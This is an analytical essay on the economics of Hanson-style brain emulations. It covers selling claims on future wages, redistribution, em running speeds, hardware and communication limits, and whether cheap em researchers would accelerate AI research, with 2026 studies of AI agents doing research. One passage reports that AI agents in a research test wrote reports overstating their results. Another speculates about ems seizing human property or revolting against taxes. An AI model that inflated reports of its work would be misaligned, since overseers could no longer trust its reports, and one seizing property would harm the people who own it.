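Suppose a 30-year-old expects to earn $40,000 a year until she is 65. At 5% interest, those wages are worth about $655,000 today, so she might sell a tenth of them for $65,000. Invested in an economy that doubles every 18 months, that would bring in about $29,000 a year, which would replace most of her wages if ems took her job. Whoever bought the claim on her wages would be left with almost nothing. Such sales spread the loss around but can't remove it. Buyers would also disappear as soon as they thought ems were close, so people could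 sell only while most others still thought ems were far away.

Diversifying is sound advice, but an ordinary fund might do much worse than the economy. Binder's fast-growing economy needs far more mines, machinery and electronics than today's, and almost no office buildings. Many of the firms that will matter most may not exist yet, or may be privately owned. Homeowners are especially exposed if, as Hanson complained, tax law encourages them to put most of their savings into one house.

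### People who own nothing

Caplan (Econlib, 2016) thinks Hanson understates how well humans would do, since by Hanson's own account they become "fabulously wealthy people of leisure almost overnight". That may be true on average, but the poorer half of the world's people own only a few per cent of its wealth, and many of them have debts. Dourado describes Hanson's scenario as one in which anyone without capital lives at subsistence, and em wages may not cover even that for a human.

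Compound growth would quickly widen the gap. In the illustrative economy, $1,000 invested for a year becomes about $4 million. A family that has to sell its last $1,000 of shares to pay the rent in the first month loses all of that. A loan then could help the family more than a generous pension two years later.

Redistribution should soon be cheap. Paying $10,000 a year to each of eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, about two-thirds of current world output. After three doublings of the economy it would cost about 8% of output, and after ten, less than 0.1%. At Hanson's rate of one doubling every 18 months, the first three would take four and a half years, and supporting people during that time is the hard part.

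Hanson wanted the proceeds of his tax on copies to go to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than if governments banned ems. He cautioned that governments are bad at identifying the losers from a change and have often failed to strike bargains that would leave everyone better off. The tax would also take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately, since each em earns so little. He also warned that especially heavy taxes might be unwise, because they would set ems apart from the rest of society and give them a reason to revolt.

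Restrepo also suggests sharing the gains through a universal income, or by treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. A public fund that bought shares in em hardware before wages fell would have two advantages over a tax. Its income would grow with the economy without a new vote every year, and it would take nothing extra from the ems. But a fund or a tax helps only the people it covers. If most ems run in a few countries, workers elsewhere can lose their wages to ems and have no claim on the proceeds.

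Competition between countries would at first limit how much governments gave their citizens. In Binder's example, two countries start out equal and could each grow by 80% a year. If one reinvests everything and the other consumes half its output, the first is more than twice as large after two years. A government that feared its rivals would be tempted to put off helping its citizens until it felt secure. Because the cost of a basic income soon falls to a small fraction of output, waiting would gain the government little after the economy's first few doublings.

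All of these schemes depend on ems continuing to respect human property. Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing it, and gets a risk of about 40% per calendar year, which implies about 100 generations a year. The illustrative em lives through 1,200 years per calendar year, or 48 generations of 25 years, which would make the risk 21%. The 0.5% is invented, and Caplan expects ems to be too docile to rebel. Hanson calls a comfortable human retirement "a reasonable hope" and offers no guarantee beyond the year or two that he expects the em era to last. Ems whose own savings depend on the same banks and courts would have some reason to leave human accounts alone, since a government that took one group's property could take theirs next.

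## Choosing the speed at which an emulation runs

Because an em's cost rises roughly in proportion to its speed, an hour of the illustrative em's experience costs about $1 however fast it runs. Where this rule holds, an employer can't save on hardware by choosing one speed over another. The choice depends on how soon the employer wants the work and who or what the em has to keep up with.

### Why cost stops being proportional to speed

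Slow ems are poor value because an em occupies the same amount of memory at any speed. El Capitan's memory could hold 43 ems, but at human speed they would leave most of its processors idle, so a subjective hour would cost about $390. Running them at forty times human speed would bring the cost below $10, if the memory could supply data fast enough. It may well not, since Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between processors, rather than raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating a mammal's brain.

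Hanson's "top cheap speed" is the highest speed at which an emulation's cost is still nearly proportional to its speed. In *Scales*, a chapter of his book, he argues that it could be a million times human speed or more if energy and cooling are cheap enough. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, at least a million times faster. Calculation could speed up by a similar factor. A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest known circuits switch in one and a half trillionths of a second. A program that needed 10,000 of those cycles to work out whether a neuron fires would take about a millionth of the time the neuron takes to react.

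Today's equipment sets much lower limits. The comparison of signal speeds assumes a computer the size of a brain. A data centre 150 metres across is about a thousand times as wide, so its signals would match the brain's fastest fibres only up to about 1,250 times human speed. An ordinary processor runs at around three billion cycles per second, which allows about 6,000 times human speed at 10,000 cycles per neuron. Adding processors also makes the machine wider. If the hardware for human speed filled a box the size of a brain, a million times as much hardware would fill a box 100 times as wide.

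The effect on cost depends on how much of the work an operator can split up. Suppose that each simulated second takes W processor-seconds of work that any number of processors can share, plus S seconds of waiting for signals that no extra processor can shorten. With n processors:

k = 1 / (S + W/n)

However large n becomes, the speed k can't exceed 1/S. The cost of a subjective hour rises in proportion to 1/(1 − kS), so it is 11% above the minimum at a tenth of the top speed, double the minimum at half, and ten times the minimum at nine-tenths. This is a version of Amdahl's law.

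In practice, waiting for data already limits how fast simulations can run. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to speed up a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 100,000 simple neurons and on the order of a billion synapses. In 2014 a computer took several minutes to simulate one second. A specialised machine reached real time in 2019, and in 2023 a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips ran the model at twenty times real time. Conventional processors could not have matched the cluster even with instant arithmetic, because exchanging data between machines would alone take them longer than the cluster took to run the model. Some of the methods would also be useless for an em. One system that ran at four times real time saved memory by generating connections from random numbers as needed, but an em's connections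 have to be those of one particular person.

A human brain has nearly a million times as many neurons as this model. The human-scale simulation by Lu and colleagues ran far slower than real time, and it would have to run roughly 100,000 times faster to reach k = 1,200.

Heat also limits speed. An em gives off the same heat per thought at any speed, so a faster em gives off more heat per second. The illustrative em, which draws about 2 megawatts at k = 1,200, would draw about 1.8 gigawatts at k = 1,000,000, the output of a large power station. A cooling system would have to remove all that heat from a machine small enough for signals to cross quickly.

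Hanson expects ems to save energy with reversible circuits, which waste less per operation the more slowly they switch. If an operation takes time t, renting the circuit costs a × t and the energy costs b/t, for some constants a and b. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which fits his forecast that ems will spend about as much on hardware rent as on energy and cooling. An em could still think quickly on slow circuits by using more of them, until signal delays limited its speed.

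### One fast em or a thousand slow ones

A firm that spends $1,000 per clock hour can run one emulation at 1,000 times human speed or 1,000 emulations at human speed. Either way, it gets 1,000 hours of experience per clock hour.

The fast em is better at work in which each step depends on the last. Suppose a large program would take one programmer 50 subjective years, including rest. At k = 1,000 she finishes in 18 days, and she remembers why she made every decision. A thousand programmers at human speed would take longer because they would have to explain their work to each other. Hanson thinks some very fast ems might spend their whole subjective lives on a single software system.

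Finishing early is also valuable when the economy doubles every month. A fixed payment due in 18 days is worth today about two-thirds of its face value. At k = 100, the same program takes six months, so the payment is worth less than 2%.

Slow ems are better for work that moves at someone else's pace. A five-minute phone call with a human customer costs about 8 cents at human speed. The same call lasts three and a half days for an em at k = 1,000 and costs $83, nearly all of it for time spent waiting for the customer. Em researchers would face a similar problem whenever they had to wait for an experiment.

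A large batch of short, separate jobs also favours many copies, because spurs cost about half as much per hour worked as one fast em on twelve-hour days. The fast em would use up its career sooner, because at k = 1,000 a hundred subjective years pass in just over five weeks. A slower em can stay in one narrow job for years of clock time and keep up with changes in it, while a fast em can handle many related tasks within a few weeks without needing meetings to coordinate them.

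### How far apart fast ems can work

Conversation becomes awkward when replies arrive late. Suppose ems can tolerate a round trip of 0.2 seconds as they experience it, which is 0.2/k seconds of clock time. Light travels 300,000 kilometres per second and has to go both ways, so the greatest distance between partners is:

d = 300,000 × 0.2 / (2k) = 30,000/k kilometres

| Speed factor | Greatest distance | Who is within reach |
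|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 km | Anyone on Earth |
| 100 | 300 km | People in the same region |
| 1,000 | 30 km | People in the same large city |
| 1,200 | 25 km | People in the same large city |
| 1,000,000 | 30 m | People in the same building |

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, which reduces the 30 kilometres to 20. Hanson gives 15 kilometres for an em at k = 1,000, which corresponds to a round trip of 0.1 subjective seconds at the speed of light. Ems farther apart can still exchange messages, but a reply from the far side of the Earth would take more than two subjective minutes at k = 1,000. Hanson wrote in 1994 that such delays would make the Earth feel bigger.

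Fast emulations have a strong reason to crowd together. When an emulation doubles its speed, the distance over which it can talk comfortably halves, so the area within reach shrinks to a quarter. If its colleagues speed up too, each needs twice the hardware, so only an eighth as many fit in that area.

Heat limits how densely ems can be packed. A million illustrative ems within 25 kilometres of a city centre would draw about 2 trillion watts, a tenth of what humanity uses now, and would heat the ground about as strongly as full midday sun. Hanson expects cooling pipes to fill roughly half the volume of em cities. He expects faster ems to be near the centre, although the very fastest would often be on the outskirts. Ems running at k = 1,000 or below could meet anyone in the city in virtual reality without moving their hardware, so they would have no commute and their cities could grow much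 larger than ours.

Some of Hanson's readers doubt that fast ems would pay for central land, since even in a cheap suburb they might have millions of others to talk to. He answers that a task requires particular people. An em could also slow down for distant calls, but one that drops from k = 1,200 to human speed for five minutes misses 100 hours of working time, and its hardware sits idle unless someone else can use it. Slowing down is therefore practical for a monthly call to head office, but not for talking to a colleague whom the em consults all day.

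Travel is even slower. Slate Star Codex notes that a one-hour flight lasts forty subjective days at a thousand times human speed. Sending the em as data is faster, but at a terabit per second, the 10^15 bits of Hanson's 1994 em still take 17 minutes to arrive. In that time, colleagues running at 1,200 times human speed experience two weeks.

### Bodies and machines

An em that works with physical objects gains nothing by thinking much faster than it can move. Smaller bodies move faster, because a shorter limb completes the same swing in less time. In 1994, Hanson described a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall, with a brain that fits inside its head and keeps up with movements about 260 times faster than ours. It would use 16 watts, and he wrote that it would glow in air or live underwater to stay cool. A person is about 260 times as tall as this body, so speed is inversely proportional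 to height. At k = 1,000, a body would be about 2 millimetres tall.

Gravity would seem weak to such an em. An object dropped from a human's head height takes 0.6 seconds to land. An object dropped from the 7-millimetre em's head height lands in less than 0.04 seconds, but the em experiences that as almost ten seconds.

The example depends on the nanomechanical computers Hanson assumed. At El Capitan's efficiency, running the same brain at the same speed would take about 4.5 megawatts, 280,000 times as much power as in the example. Tiny bodies are also weak, because strength depends on the cross-section of a muscle. A body 260 times shorter can exert only about 1/68,000 of the force, so it could assemble small parts very quickly but could not lift a brick.

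For work with large objects, Hanson suggested keeping the brain in one place and operating a body remotely. The em could then run about as fast as the body or machine can respond. An em driving a lorry needs to react only about as fast as a human driver, because the lorry can't turn any sooner. A faster em might steer several lorries in turn, though it would have to be sure that no two needed steering at the same moment.

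The same reasoning applies to the first ems in any job. Most of their co-workers will be human, and the machines around them will be designed for human reaction times, so Hanson expected little gain from running them much faster. As ems take over more of the work, communities of ems can agree to run faster.

### Matching speeds within a firm

Colleagues who talk often need to think at similar speeds. Hanson expects ems to settle into a few standard speeds, each about eight times the one below it, such as 150 and 1,200 times human speed. When ems from different groups meet, the slower one should usually speed up. Its extra thinking costs the same per subjective hour, and nobody has to wait, but the em needs access to faster hardware and a quick way to move to it.

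Firms could also use speed to shorten absences. Slate Star Codex describes an em that takes a week's holiday at a thousand times its normal speed and returns to work ten minutes later. This saves calendar time but not money, since the firm still pays for a week of experience. If the illustrative em rested at eight times its working speed, it would be available 94% of the time instead of two-thirds, but each hour of work would still cost $1.50 in hardware.

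#### Whether bosses would be faster than their staff

Hanson expects managers to run faster than the people they manage, so that each can supervise more of them. In his example, a firm has 256 workers in teams of four, with a boss for each team. If each manager supervises four people, the 64 team bosses need 21 managers above them, in three levels. A single emulation running 21 times as fast could do the work of all 21. The firm would pay for the same number of subjective hours, and one mind would hold all the information that the 21 managers would have had to pass up and down the hierarchy.

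If the firm sped up everybody to 16 times the original speed, sixteen workers, four team bosses and one chief could do the same work with 21 minds instead of 321, and would need far less memory. But Hanson argues that fast ems have to live close together on expensive land, and that finishing most tasks much earlier brings little reward.

His point about land depends on the starting speed. If the workers start at human speed, the faster team runs at k = 16 and its members can be almost 1,900 kilometres apart, so land hardly matters. If they start at k = 1,200, the faster team runs at k = 19,200 and has to fit within about 1.6 kilometres, along with everyone else it deals with. A firm may also need its 256 workers for 256 different skills, or its customers may require them to run at a certain speed. In those cases it makes sense to speed up only the boss. Otherwise the smaller, faster team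 looks better.

Another reader suggested the reverse arrangement, in which a slow boss has fast staff who explore many possibilities and return with results almost instantly from the boss's point of view. That could suit an investor who sets a goal and then judges the outcome. It would not work for daily management, because if a boss at human speed takes ten minutes to answer a question, staff at k = 1,000 wait about a week. Hanson's case for fast bosses is therefore strongest where staff need frequent decisions. He considers the case for fast bosses stronger than his case that fast ems would have higher status in general.

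### Why 1,200 times human speed

Hanson's estimate of the typical speed starts from the length of a career. He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that an em might have a useful career of about a subjective century. If the economy changes too much in that time, the em's training goes out of date before it has finished using it. Hanson therefore expects ems to run fast enough to fit a career into one doubling of the economy:

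k = career length ÷ doubling time

If a career lasts 100 subjective years and the economy doubles every month, k is 1,200 and the career takes one calendar month. At k = 120 it would take ten months, during which the economy would grow about a thousandfold.

| Doubling time | Speed that fits a century into one doubling |
|---|---|
| 15 years, as today | 7 |
| 2 years | 50 |
| 1 year | 100 |
| 1 month | 1,200 |
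| 1 week | 5,200 |

An em economy built with today's factories would probably take one to two years to double, which gives a typical speed of only 50 to 100. A forecaster who doubts monthly doubling but keeps k at 1,200 needs another reason for the high speed.

The rule may also be too strict. A person who works for 40 years today sees the economy double two to three times, and most people keep up. Ems who could cope with as much change per career would need a speed of only 450 in the monthly economy. Each doubling should also change jobs less than it does now, since Hanson expects much of the growth to come from making more ems rather than from new methods.

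The rule fits spurs poorly, because they have no careers. If a firm keeps copying the same trained em from a file, the em's skills become outdated as calendar time passes, however fast the copies run, so speed protects the investment in training only if the firm uses the training quickly.

The need to talk is the main reason for ems not to run much faster than 1,200 times human speed. At that speed an em can still converse with anyone within 25 kilometres, roughly the extent of a large city. Hanson's figure of about a thousand is therefore a reasonable compromise if the economy doubles monthly, although the argument doesn't determine the speed to within a factor of three or so.

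### Retiring at a slow speed

An em that can no longer compete for work can make its savings last by slowing down. In Scott Alexander's example on Slate Star Codex, an em costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has saved $10. At a thousandth of that speed it costs 10 cents a year, which is what the $10 earns at 1% interest. The em can live on the interest indefinitely, but about twenty years pass for every week it experiences. Alexander also describes thousands of copies of an em that pool their savings and delete all but one, chosen at random, so that the survivor can retire in comfort.

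The example leaves out the cost of memory. If storing the em accounted for even $1 of the $100, that dollar would remain after the slowdown, and the em would need about $110 in savings instead of $10. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains that slowing down stops being worthwhile around the speed at which memory and computing cost the same. Hanson used figures Grace had gathered to estimate that the slowest ems would run at between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth.

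That range looks too slow on present figures. A retired em can keep its data on ordinary disks because it doesn't need fast access. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, disks for 125 terabytes cost about 6 cents an hour over five years. If computing costs $1 per subjective hour, the disks cost more than the computing only below about a seventeenth of human speed. Even with Zanichelli and colleagues' much higher estimate of computing, the two costs are equal at about a hundred-thousandth of human speed.

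The risk of slow retirement is that the world changes quickly around the retiree. While the illustrative em was working, the economy doubled once per century of the em's experience. At a thousandth of its working speed, the em experiences only five weeks between doublings. For Alexander's retiree, the economy would double more than once an hour, if it could keep growing like that.

Wars and financial collapses also happen on clock time. If a disaster that destroys the data centre is likely about once in ten years, a working em at k = 1,200 can expect 12,000 subjective years before one, while a retired em at a thousandth of human speed can expect less than four days. Alexander imagines such a retiree dying in a nuclear war after a couple of subjective minutes. Even a milder crisis would be hard to survive without a trustworthy guardian running at normal speed, because a week-long bank failure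 would last only about ten minutes for the retiree.

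## Estimating how far cheap copies speed up research

In 2015 a commenter on Hanson's post *Em Scale Economies* argued that ems would soon develop the AI that replaced them. Hanson had estimated that general AI was up to four centuries away at past rates of progress. Fewer than 10,000 people then worked on AI, so the commenter estimated that at most 4 million researcher-years of work remained. Once em wages had fallen to near subsistence, any government or large company could afford to pay for all of that work, and general AI would arrive soon afterwards.

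The illustrative em costs $8,760 per subjective year, so 4 million subjective years cost $35 billion. The largest technology companies each spend more than that on research every year. The $35 billion estimate is a little high, because an em that works two of every three hours puts in about 5,840 hours a year, nearly three times as many as a human researcher.

Four centuries now looks far too long, but the argument holds for any starting estimate. If the same 10,000 people had only forty years of work left, ems could do that work for $3.5 billion.

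A weaker assumption in the argument is that a researcher-year is worth the same however many researchers are working. If progress rises only with the square root of their number, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. Doing 400 years of work in one year would then take 400 × 400 = 160,000 times as many researchers, or 1.6 billion ems. Running them for the year would cost $14 trillion, more than a tenth of world output.

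More generally, if 1% more researchers speed up progress by λ%, the number needed to finish in T years is:

N = 10,000 × (400/T)^(1/λ)

| λ | Ems needed to finish in one year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional) | 4 million | $35 billion |
| 0.75 | 29 million | $260 billion |
| 0.5 (square root) | 1.6 billion | $14 trillion |
| 0.3 | 4.7 trillion | $41 quadrillion |
| 0.2 | 100 quadrillion | $900 quintillion |

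If research speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers, the total cost is inversely proportional to the time allowed. A government willing to wait ten years would therefore need only 16 million ems and $1.4 trillion.

These ems all run at human speed. An employer could instead run 10,000 ems at 400 times human speed, which also supplies 4 million researcher-years in one calendar year. If speeding up researchers doesn't bring the diminishing returns that adding more of them does, the project again costs $35 billion. At 1,200 times human speed, the same team would finish in four months for the same money. One company could finance a $35 billion project, but only the largest governments could afford $14 trillion, so the forecast depends heavily on whether a faster researcher is worth more than several slow ones.

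### Why speed might be worth more than numbers

A team of 10,000 ems at k = 400 would do in one year the research that 10,000 humans would do in four centuries. Each researcher could read the results of one subjective year before planning the next year's work. If 1.6 billion ems instead have one year at human speed, nearly all of them have to start before anyone has finished, and thousands of teams will try the same obvious idea.

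*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes time as the ability of events to happen one after another. For example, engineers couldn't invent the transistor until somebody had discovered electricity and told them about it. Yudkowsky notes that Intel hadn't doubled its research staff to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast, which suggests that the company expected most of its gains from discoveries that build on earlier ones. His general impression is that an extra decade does far more for a science than extra scientists do, though he says he knows only a handful of fields well.

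He also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. About 5,000 voted on a typical move. Together they played much better than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading their online discussions, which makes the game weaker evidence. The game also isn't a fair test of ems, since most of the voters were ordinary players, whereas a firm could field 5,000 copies of its best player. However, those copies would tend to overlook the same moves.

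Copying ems would reduce waste in large research fields no matter how fast the ems run, since nobody would have to train each scientist separately. But ems would still have to explain their ideas to each other in words.

Running ems faster might also shorten the delay caused by scientists who refuse to give up old theories. Yudkowsky quotes Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths triumph when their opponents die. If Planck is right, progress depends partly on how quickly one generation replaces another. At k = 400, an em finishes a century-long career in three calendar months, and a younger copy can then take over.

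But discoveries may become harder as a field advances, however fast the researchers work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) models economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity, and finds that productivity falling across many industries. Maintaining the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

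If AI research is similar, the commenter's 4 million researcher-years may be far too few. Hanson got four centuries by extrapolating from past progress, which the field made while it was growing. If the field had to grow by 2% a year to maintain its pace, four centuries of work starting from 10,000 people would take about 1.4 billion researcher-years. That much research by ems would cost $12 trillion, however fast they ran. The $35 billion estimate therefore holds only if fast ems avoid getting in each other's way and the remaining problems are not much harder than the ones already solved.

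### Hanson's objections

Hanson told the commenter that researcher-years were the wrong measure. He later gave his reasons when he answered a more extreme version of the argument. In that version, a million ems, each 100 times as good as an average researcher, run at a million times human speed and finish three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second.

Hanson's simplest objection is cost. At $1 per subjective hour, that team would cost $1 trillion per clock hour, so the em economy would have to grow far larger than today's economy before anyone could afford it. By then, Hanson says, there would have been a whole em era. This is a good answer to the extreme version but not to the commenter's, because a team of 10,000 ems at k = 400 would cost $4 million per clock hour.

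Hanson also doubts that copying a star researcher would multiply progress by 100. Some researchers publish many times more than others, but this is partly because they picked topics that worked out, and young copies assigned to other topics would have published less. Peter McCluskey, in *AGI Timelines* (2016), thinks Hanson goes too far in leaving talent out. He cites an estimate by the economist Garrett Jones that 40 extra IQ points raise a country's productivity by 50%, and reasons that AI research should benefit more than work such as lorry driving. He therefore finds it plausible that cleverer ems would more than double the pace of AI progress. A factor of two is still small next to the 400-fold gap between $35 billion and $14 trillion.

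The commenter also suggested that AI researchers could learn from studying ems' brains. Hanson expected this to help by less than a factor of two, because reading another programmer's tangled code is a poor way to learn to write code.

He also points out that cheap researchers would speed up every field that doesn't have to wait for slow physical processes, so AI research might gain little on the rest of the economy. That matters to forecasters who, like Hanson, measure progress in economic doublings. But speedups elsewhere wouldn't slow AI research in calendar time, and faster progress in chip-making would help it.

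A more basic objection is that most innovation doesn't come from formal research, so doubling the number of researchers falls well short of doubling innovation. This objection is persuasive for farming or retail, where people find many improvements while doing the job. It is probably weaker for AI, because the companies that build the leading systems also employ the people who invent the methods. Still, AI depends on chips, data and software tools that come from elsewhere. If half of AI progress came from such sources and those sources didn't speed up, even infinitely fast AI researchers could only double the pace.

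Finally, Hanson argues that if progress were proportional to the number of researchers, the world would be spending far too little on them, and countries that spent more would grow much faster. He sees no strong relationship between research spending and growth. But a country can also grow by using research that others paid for, and a comparison between countries misses that benefit.

### What the studies behind the square root measured

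Hanson writes that where economists have measured the relationship, progress seems to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers. Slate Star Codex complained that Hanson's book supports this with one study of government-funded farm research, and that private research often has much larger effects. McCluskey found that the book also cites a second study, which covers all research spending in 30 countries, though neither study measures quite what the argument needs.

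The farm study, *The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research* (Alston, Andersen and colleagues, 2010), related farm productivity in 48 American states between 1949 and 2002 to public spending on research and advice to farmers over the previous 50 years. It combined each state's past spending into a "knowledge stock", giving the most weight to spending from about 24 years earlier. A state with a 1% larger stock of its own had about 0.32% higher productivity. A 1% increase in research by the federal government and other states added about 0.24%. Doubling both would therefore raise productivity by about 47%, close to the 41% expected if productivity rises with the square root of research.

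However, this is the effect on the level of productivity, while the commenter's argument depends on how fast that level rises. Apart from weights for timing, the study's equations add up spending, so twice as many researchers working for half as long would build the same stock of knowledge. If AI research worked that way, researcher-years would be the right measure after all, and adding researchers would help as much as speeding them up. But Alston and colleagues assumed that spending adds up this way and did not test it, so their results can't settle the question.

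The study also weakens Hanson's claim that the world isn't badly underinvesting in research. At 3% interest, an extra dollar of state research returned an average of $21 to the state that spent it and $32 to the country as a whole. About a third of the benefit went to other states, a spillover that comparisons between countries would miss. These figures amount to a yearly return of 9 or 10%, which is good but not exceptional, because the benefits take decades to arrive.

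If that delay stayed the same in an em economy, an investor who could double her money every month would have no reason to fund research that pays off in 24 years. Some of the delay is thinking time, which ems could shorten, but some of it is spent waiting for crops to grow and for farmers to decide whether to try something new.

The second study, *R&D, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Ulku, 2004), comes closer to measuring the speed of innovation. It compares each country's stock of research spending with the number of patents its inventors applied for in the United States between 1981 and 1997. In the richer countries with large markets, a 1% larger stock was associated with about 0.2% more innovation. Elsewhere, research spending had no significant effect. With λ = 0.2, a company would need more than ten million ems for every human alive to finish the commenter's four centuries of work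 in a year.

That is a reason to distrust the figure rather than to dismiss em researchers. Ulku warns that patents and research budgets don't capture everything they are meant to measure, and one patent can be worth a thousand others. The calculation also extrapolates from a pattern among existing countries to a 10-trillion-fold increase in researchers. Even the square root requires a 160,000-fold increase, well beyond anything economists have observed. A forecaster can reasonably use λ = 0.5 as a middle value for adding more researchers at human speed, as long as they don't mistake it for a measurement.

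### Experiments that take the same time at any speed

Fast ems have a problem that numerous ems don't, because an experiment takes as long as it takes. Amdahl's law, which limits an em's own speed, applies here too. If a share f of research time goes on waiting that no amount of fast thinking can shorten, running researchers at k times human speed makes research faster by:

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

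With f at 10%, a 1,200-fold increase in thinking speed makes research only about ten times faster. The commenter's 400 years of work would take 40 years.

| Share of research time that can't be shortened | Speed-up at k = 50 | Speed-up at k = 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 34 | 92 |
| 0.1% | 48 | 546 |

When a tenth of the time is waiting, researchers at k = 1,200 are barely more useful than researchers at k = 50, and much more expensive if they keep running while they wait. In those 40 years, each em would do about 360 subjective years of work and spend 48,000 waiting. An employer would have to pause its researchers between results or give each of them many projects at once.

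Copying can reduce the waiting, because a firm could start both possible follow-ups to an experiment before the result shows which one it needs. But the number of possibilities doubles with each step. Preparing for ten yes-or-no results in advance means running up to 1,024 versions of the next experiment, and most of that work is wasted.

The share of research time spent waiting varies widely between fields. Theoretical mathematics involves almost no waiting, while particle physicists wait years for a new accelerator. Yudkowsky suggests that doubling astronomers' thinking speed might not help them much, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. He argues that most fields are less constrained than that, because most laboratories close at night. If instruments were the bottleneck, laboratories would run them around the clock, as astronomers do.

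That observation applies only to researchers working at human speed. A laboratory that is idle for 16 hours a day can do at most three times as many experiments by staying open. Ems at k = 1,200 would use up that spare capacity immediately, and would then have to compete for laboratory time as astronomers do for telescope time. Yudkowsky expects money to flow into faster instruments once slow ones hold research back, but he accepts that building them takes time, which could limit how quickly research accelerates.

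Waiting for experiments should slow AI research less than most sciences, since its experiments are computer programs and researchers can often finish them sooner by using more processors. Even so, a three-month training run would last 300 subjective years for an em at k = 1,200. Em researchers would therefore have strong reasons to learn what they could from small, quick experiments, and to accept that the value of some methods only becomes clear at full scale.

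### AI workers as a test case

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, are one kind of researcher that companies can already copy cheaply. So far, copying them has not replaced human researchers.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents had never seen the human method, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 managed 2%. Both wrote reports that made their results sound better than they were. Two newer models did better without fully succeeding, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

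*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had originally studied those questions rejected both results. The weakness also appears outside research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met the standard the group expects of an employee.

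These results show that copying a researcher is of little use unless the original can do the whole job, because a thousand copies of a researcher with poor judgement will produce a lot of poor research. The results are less relevant to ems, who would have the judgement of the people they came from. They may also soon be out of date, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

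Programming is a better guide to what happens when part of a job suddenly takes much less time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share the firm later reversed didn't rise. But according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

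The waiting-time formula fits this gap. If coding became 2.8 times faster and nothing else changed, a 30% increase in releases implies that coding was about 36% of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The other 64% of the work presumably includes deciding what to build, checking that it works and getting colleagues to agree.

Ems could also do those things as fast as they could write code. The programming studies therefore underestimate the speedup for a research group made up entirely of ems. The studies apply better to the first ems, who would have to wait for human managers to approve their plans.

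#### How much faster research has become at one company

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment drew on confidential information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the published assessment concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

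METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. He reasons that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for their experiments, and that this extra computing power accounts for some of the acceleration. He infers this from Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders would need the company's records to check it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its research AI performs and how it divides up its computing power, which should help outsiders check.

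A doubling in a year is impressive, especially since the agents couldn't do the whole job. But a company can start thousands of agents in an afternoon, so the increase would have been much larger if progress were proportional to their number.

### Whether computing power would limit em researchers

Tadepalli's argument uses a simple model of software progress, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

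progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Labour here includes work by humans and AI, and computing means the processing power available for experiments. Each is of limited use without the other, because researchers supply the ideas and need computing to test them.

Suppose an AI laboratory replaces its staff with the same number of ems at k = 1,200 and buys no more computers for experiments. Its labour grows 1,200-fold, and progress becomes about 49 times faster. Matching the commenter's 400-fold increase would take 54,000 times as much labour, or 540 million ems at human speed, costing $4.7 trillion.

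An exponent of 0.55 is very close to the 0.5 of Hanson's square root, but it has a different cause. Returns diminish in this model because researchers run short of experiments, so speeding ems up brings the same diminishing returns as adding more of them. If the laboratory increases computing in step with labour, progress stays proportional to total labour.

The cost of that remedy depends on why ems are cheap. If each human researcher now uses $100,000 of computing a year for experiments, 4 million researcher-years would need $400 billion of it at today's prices, more than ten times the cost of the ems. But hardware has to become cheaper before ems can cost $1 an hour. If Hanson's low estimate of the computing a brain needs is correct, it has to become ten times cheaper, which brings the cost of the experiments down to $40 billion, about the same as the cost of the ems. If Zanichelli and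 colleagues' human-scale estimate is correct, it has to become 100,000 times cheaper, and the experiments cost almost nothing. Either way, anyone who can afford the researchers can probably afford the experiments. Building the extra computers may still take time, and AI companies might by then be running much larger experiments than they do now.

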